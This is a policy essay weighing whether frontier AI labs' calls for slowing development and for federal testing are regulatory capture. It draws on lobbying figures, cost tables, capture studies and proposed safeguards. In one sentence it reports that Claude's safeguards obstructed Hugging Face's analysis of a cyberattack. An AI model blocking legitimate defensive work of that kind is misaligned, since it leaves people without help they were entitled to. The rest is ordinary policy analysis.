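Amodei's outline would slow his own company, but it would also slow any rival close enough to overtake it. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei first called for pacing, David Sacks wrote a post telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He argued that the two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they refused to act without their preferred regulation, he said, the public would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

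Sacks had been making the charge for over a year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his earlier remarks. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" that threatened American start-ups. In August 2026 he compared federal testing of models to the queue at the DMV, the state office that issues driving licenses.

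### How pacing could protect the leaders

The charge of regulatory capture could be true even if no one is lying about the danger, because a leading lab that expects its rivals to catch up gains from a rule that slows everyone. Townhall's September article on capture puts the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) about four months behind the best closed ones, and predicts that the gap will close unless Washington keeps it open. The American Conservative adds a financial motive, arguing that the leading labs spend enormous sums on training and that a general slowdown would let them spend less without fear of a more aggressive competitor.

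Compliance also takes a larger share of a small firm's income than of a big firm's. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them or add a safeguard later, so it can't obey a rule that requires either. If such rules stopped open-weight releases, defenders would lose access to useful models too. When Hugging Face needed to analyze the July attack, Claude's safeguards got in the way, so the company used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model.

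Finally, the labs and their donors would supply much of the expertise. Townhall expects a new agency to draw its advisers from nonprofits funded by Anthropic's investors, and METR's ties to that community are already disputed.

Critics on the left make a similar case. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but says every proposal in his plan benefits Anthropic, because the plan would make all labs adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already performs. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. Hanley and Rao, who dismissed the antitrust exemption as a ruse, write from the anti-monopoly left.

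Both camps would rather rely on liability. Karpf cites Lina Khan's view that the FTC could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Townhall argues that an audit costs about the same whatever a company sells, whereas liability grows with the damage its products do, and complains that Amodei ignored liability in his September essay. His November outline kept existing liability in place, which answers that complaint. Lawsuits alone may still not be enough, since a court can award damages only after the harm.

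In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in October. By December 1 it had done so at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. Goble (2026) reports in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that the investor Michael Burry dismissed the industry's warnings as "hype and puffery". Warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful does also advertise its power.

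But the sale explains the timing better than it explains the position, because only the call to slow down was new in September. The American Conservative, which calls the plan a cartel, also notes that Amodei recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to a Senate committee in 2023. In June 2026, three months before the essay on pacing, he called for compulsory outside testing and for government power to block unsafe releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted at the time that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

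### What a $20 million rule costs

Goble suggests asking who could afford to comply. Suppose a law requires security work, tests and audits that cost every developer $20 million a year.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- |
| $100 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $47 billion | About 0.04% |

The smallest developer might have to abandon its model, while the largest would barely be affected, so the burden depends mostly on whom the law exempts. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal law with the same exemption would cost the smallest firm nothing.

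However, an exemption creates a cliff. A company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would suddenly owe $20 million, ten times the revenue it had added. Congress could reduce this jump by having a public body run the tests and charge each developer covered by the law 0.1% of its revenue. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, and one with $47 billion would pay $47 million. Each company would still pay for its own security and staff, so some fixed cost would remain.

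Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since under a revenue threshold a start-up with billions from investors but no sales would be exempt whatever it built. Amodei's June proposal used computing power instead, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). That threshold would cover the well-funded start-up but exempt small ones. A company that can pay $1 billion for a training run can pay another 2% for tests. But training gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would gradually reach smaller companies unless someone kept raising it.

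Delay can hurt a newcomer more than the tests do. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and has no other product would spend $100 million with no revenue if a regulator held its first model for two months, while an established lab could keep selling its older models. Amodei's waiting period avoids this harm because it restricts research with a new model, not its sale. A release gate delays sales, so a small company needs a firm deadline for the regulator's answer.

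### Would the leaders keep their lead?

On a hypothetical scale of ability, the leader's model scores 100 and a follower's scores 94. Both improve by 12 points a year, so the follower is six months behind. A new rule limits any company whose model scores 100 or more to gains of 6 points a year. When the follower reaches 100 six months later, the leader is at 103. After that both gain 6 points a year, so the follower stays six months behind, even though the gap in ability has halved from 6 points to 3.

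Now suppose the follower had been improving by 18 points a year. Without the rule, it would have caught up after a year and then passed the leader. With the rule, it reaches 100 after four months and then stays four months behind while the rule lasts. The critics are right about this case, because a speed limit that is the same for everyone above a fixed level protects a leader from a faster rival, even if nobody designed it to.

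A rule that slows only the most capable company has the opposite effect. The original follower, at 12 points a year, catches up in a year. The effect of a waiting period falls somewhere in between, because a wait sets a lab back more when its new models do research very quickly. If the leaders are ahead because their AI is better at research, a wait therefore sets them back more than their followers.

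The claim about open-weight models is separate from the claim about cost. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed to Amodei's plan, and the same article reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year. A $20 million bill is about 0.03% of that. Meta's difficulty would be meeting the rule's requirements, such as being able to withdraw a model. That requirement would help Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, but it might also be justified, because nobody can take back a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. A regulator could limit the rule's harm to open-weight developers by restricting open release only when a model adds significantly to what people can already download.

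### What the labs have given up, and what they have lobbied for

Defenders of the labs point to the sacrifices the labs have already made for caution. OpenAI stopped training twice and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks. In September, before most of this happened, Sacks argued that slowing down is good business, because an AI company faces huge liability if its products enable a damaging cyberattack and because customers prefer predictable models. He is right that a sacrifice doesn't prove an unselfish motive. But he had also promised goodwill to labs that slowed down without waiting for Washington, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so to some extent.

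The claim that labs want a slowdown to save money is weaker. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many of them running years ahead. A company can't save money it has already promised to spend, so these contracts mostly give it a reason to hurry.

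Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company lobbied Congress in 2025 against a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI. The lobbying annoyed Trump's officials at a time when most technology executives were courting the White House. A company that wanted only light federal rules would have welcomed the bill, which would have freed it from state laws. A skeptic could reply that fifty sets of state rules hurt start-ups more than they hurt Anthropic.

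OpenAI's record points more towards lighter rules. In March 2025 it offered to work with the government in exchange for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). By the summer of 2026 it was lobbying on antitrust protection for sharing information.

The history of lobbying by technology companies is mildly reassuring. Ball opposes a central AI regulator, but he wrote in 2025 that these companies had been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for new barriers against competitors. He thinks large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. A year later, Amodei called for a federal power to block releases, which is an exception to that pattern whatever his reasons.

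Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and points out that he called for safety rules long before he had the power to impose any. Goble is more suspicious, but writes that a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist.

### What researchers had found before the dispute

The best-known study of capture in American AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, which dates from early 2024. It draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts treated each channel of influence as important.

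| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | What it looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A lab presents its own safety policy as the model for a law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials in private or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research or supply its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | A developer withholds facts about its training data |
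| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and events |

The numbers count how often experts raised a channel but don't measure how well the channel works. The sample was small and not random, and the study looked only at harmful corporate influence in the United States. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

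The interviewees mostly feared weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. One expert thought AI developers weren't seeking regulatory barriers because they had yet to sell their products successfully, and another thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs billions. The first reason no longer holds. Karpf reports that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row before its share sale. A former congressional staffer raised a point closer to the later dispute, suggesting that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them.

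Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases. The most common were narratives that portray regulation as needless, such as "regulation stifles innovation", followed by companies breaking laws or stretching their meaning.

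That method detects arguments that fit a pattern, but such an argument can still be correct, since some regulation does stifle innovation. Both studies also cover years in which companies mostly resisted new rules. They are good evidence that AI companies try to weaken regulation, but they provide little evidence about labs that ask for more of it.

### Lobbying and campaign money in 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to filings summarized in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These amounts are not unusual in Washington; Google regularly spends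 more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

The filings list subjects but not what a company wanted. Exame cautions that they show neither support nor opposition, and that a declared expense does not prove that the spending changed a decision. An official trying to detect capture would learn more from the draft amendments that lobbyists handed over.

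Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Half of that came from Anthropic, about seven times what the company spent on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. On the other side, Leading the Future raised $125 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

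The two groups opposed each other directly in the congressional race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that voters elected 10 of the 17 candidates Public First backed and 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, which inflates its success rate. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million.

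Anthropic's money and Brockman's went to opposite sides, so the spending does not look like a joint campaign by the leading labs to obtain a protective law. But Anthropic has helped elect some of the people who may write the rules it will have to follow, including Scott Wiener, the architect of California's AI law, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's. If they later support a provision that favors Anthropic, it will be hard to tell whether they are acting out of gratitude or conviction.

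### How to tell capture from caution

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A company can obtain a harmful rule out of sincere concern or a rule the public needs out of greed, so an executive's sincerity does not show whether a rule is capture under this definition. It is more useful to ask whether the rule contains features that help the firm and do nothing for safety. Amodei's proposals can be compared with what a self-serving plan would probably contain.

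| Feature | A self-serving plan would | Anthropic's position by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small companies | Bind them too | Exempts companies well behind the frontier |
| Liability | Trade it for compliance | Keeps existing liability |
| State laws | Replace them with a weaker federal law | Federal minimum; states can go further in most areas |
| Length of the wait | Match what Anthropic already does | 60 to 90 days for everyone, against its own 14 |
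| Choice of evaluators | Let each lab choose | Chose its own; its outline would add testing by agencies or licensed testers |
| Thresholds | Let labs write them | An agency would set them, but the outline gives no values |

This seems to reflect better on Anthropic than its critics allow. But Anthropic has proposed only an outline, and companies usually win favorable terms when the detailed rules are drafted. Wei and colleagues note that many AI companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anthropic could use the two open items to its advantage by asking for thresholds that its own models already satisfy, or for a list of approved evaluators containing only organizations it already works with.

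Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing a company's voluntary promises for four things: an identifiable person who owns the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested while outsiders watched. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely has none of these, though the 14-day wait does include a number.

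A harder test would offer the labs a rule without the private benefits. Suppose Congress proposed the same waiting period, but with government-assigned evaluators, fees in proportion to revenue and no antitrust exemption. A lab that mainly fears an accident should still support it. If a lab dropped its support because it could no longer choose its evaluator, that would be fairly strong evidence for Sacks's charge.

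### Safeguards against capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The most useful safeguards address the gap in knowledge between companies and regulators.

von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, warns that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, which leaves officials dependent on the industry's account of its own technology. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Paying 50 public specialists that much would cost an agency $20 million a year, about 0.04% of the revenue of the largest company in the cost example. That is small relative to the importance of the decisions they would judge. The money should come from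 taxes or a compulsory fee.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed bringing a public interest group into the dealings between a regulator and a company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to sue a company that breaks the law, so the regulator could not make a secret deal. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that companies might capture the group as well, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

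In AI, that competition is essential. If Townhall is right about who funds the safety nonprofits, giving one of them a seat might only add another ally of Anthropic. Consumer groups, labor unions and open-weight developers would bring different interests, though a few members would need security clearance to see test results that could help an attacker. These groups should be involved early. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the stage before a first draft may matter most, because it sets how everyone frames the problem.

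Officials could log every meeting with a lab about a threshold and publish the drafts that the lab submitted. Wei and colleagues used similar records to report that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts they consulted doubted that disclosure is enough by itself. It does let others act, for example by asking for equal time with officials.

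Elizabeth Kelly ran the federal institute that became CAISI, then joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests she did anyone a favor, but officials who hope for a lab job face the same temptation as embedded evaluators to go easy on labs. Congress could bar senior testers from joining any lab they had assessed until, say, a year after they leave the agency, and pay them during that year. A much longer ban would deter the people the agency needs most.

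A law about a technology that changes every few months should come up for review. But if a safety duty expires automatically, its opponents only have to block the renewal. It would be safer to put expiry dates on the benefits companies receive, such as an antitrust exemption or a safe harbor from lawsuits, so that the companies have to justify renewing them. The safety duties would continue until Congress repealed them, and an independent body would update the thresholds each year.

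### When fear of capture leaves no rule

A company that opposes regulation can also benefit from claims of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues question whether some who make these claims are sincere, and cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example. According to Scripps News, the firm's founders are among the largest investors in AI companies. They also fund Leading the Future. Wei and colleagues also cite research on Boston, where the claim that regulators served the taxi industry helped justify deregulating it.

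Opponents of a law have an advantage because they need to win only once. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a chill on new rules that spread from the United States to the EU as critics called regulation needless friction. Voters seem to want more regulation. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC survey in which 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% disagreed.

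Blocking a law would not give start-ups an open market either. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that several layers of the AI industry, from computing to models, are already highly concentrated, that this may hold back innovation, and that regulation could help businesses that build on the models. Under the White House accord, six companies would also keep writing their own standards and choosing their own auditors. Anyone worried that the labs will write the rules should worry at least as much about that arrangement as about a statute, which opponents can read, amend and challenge in court.
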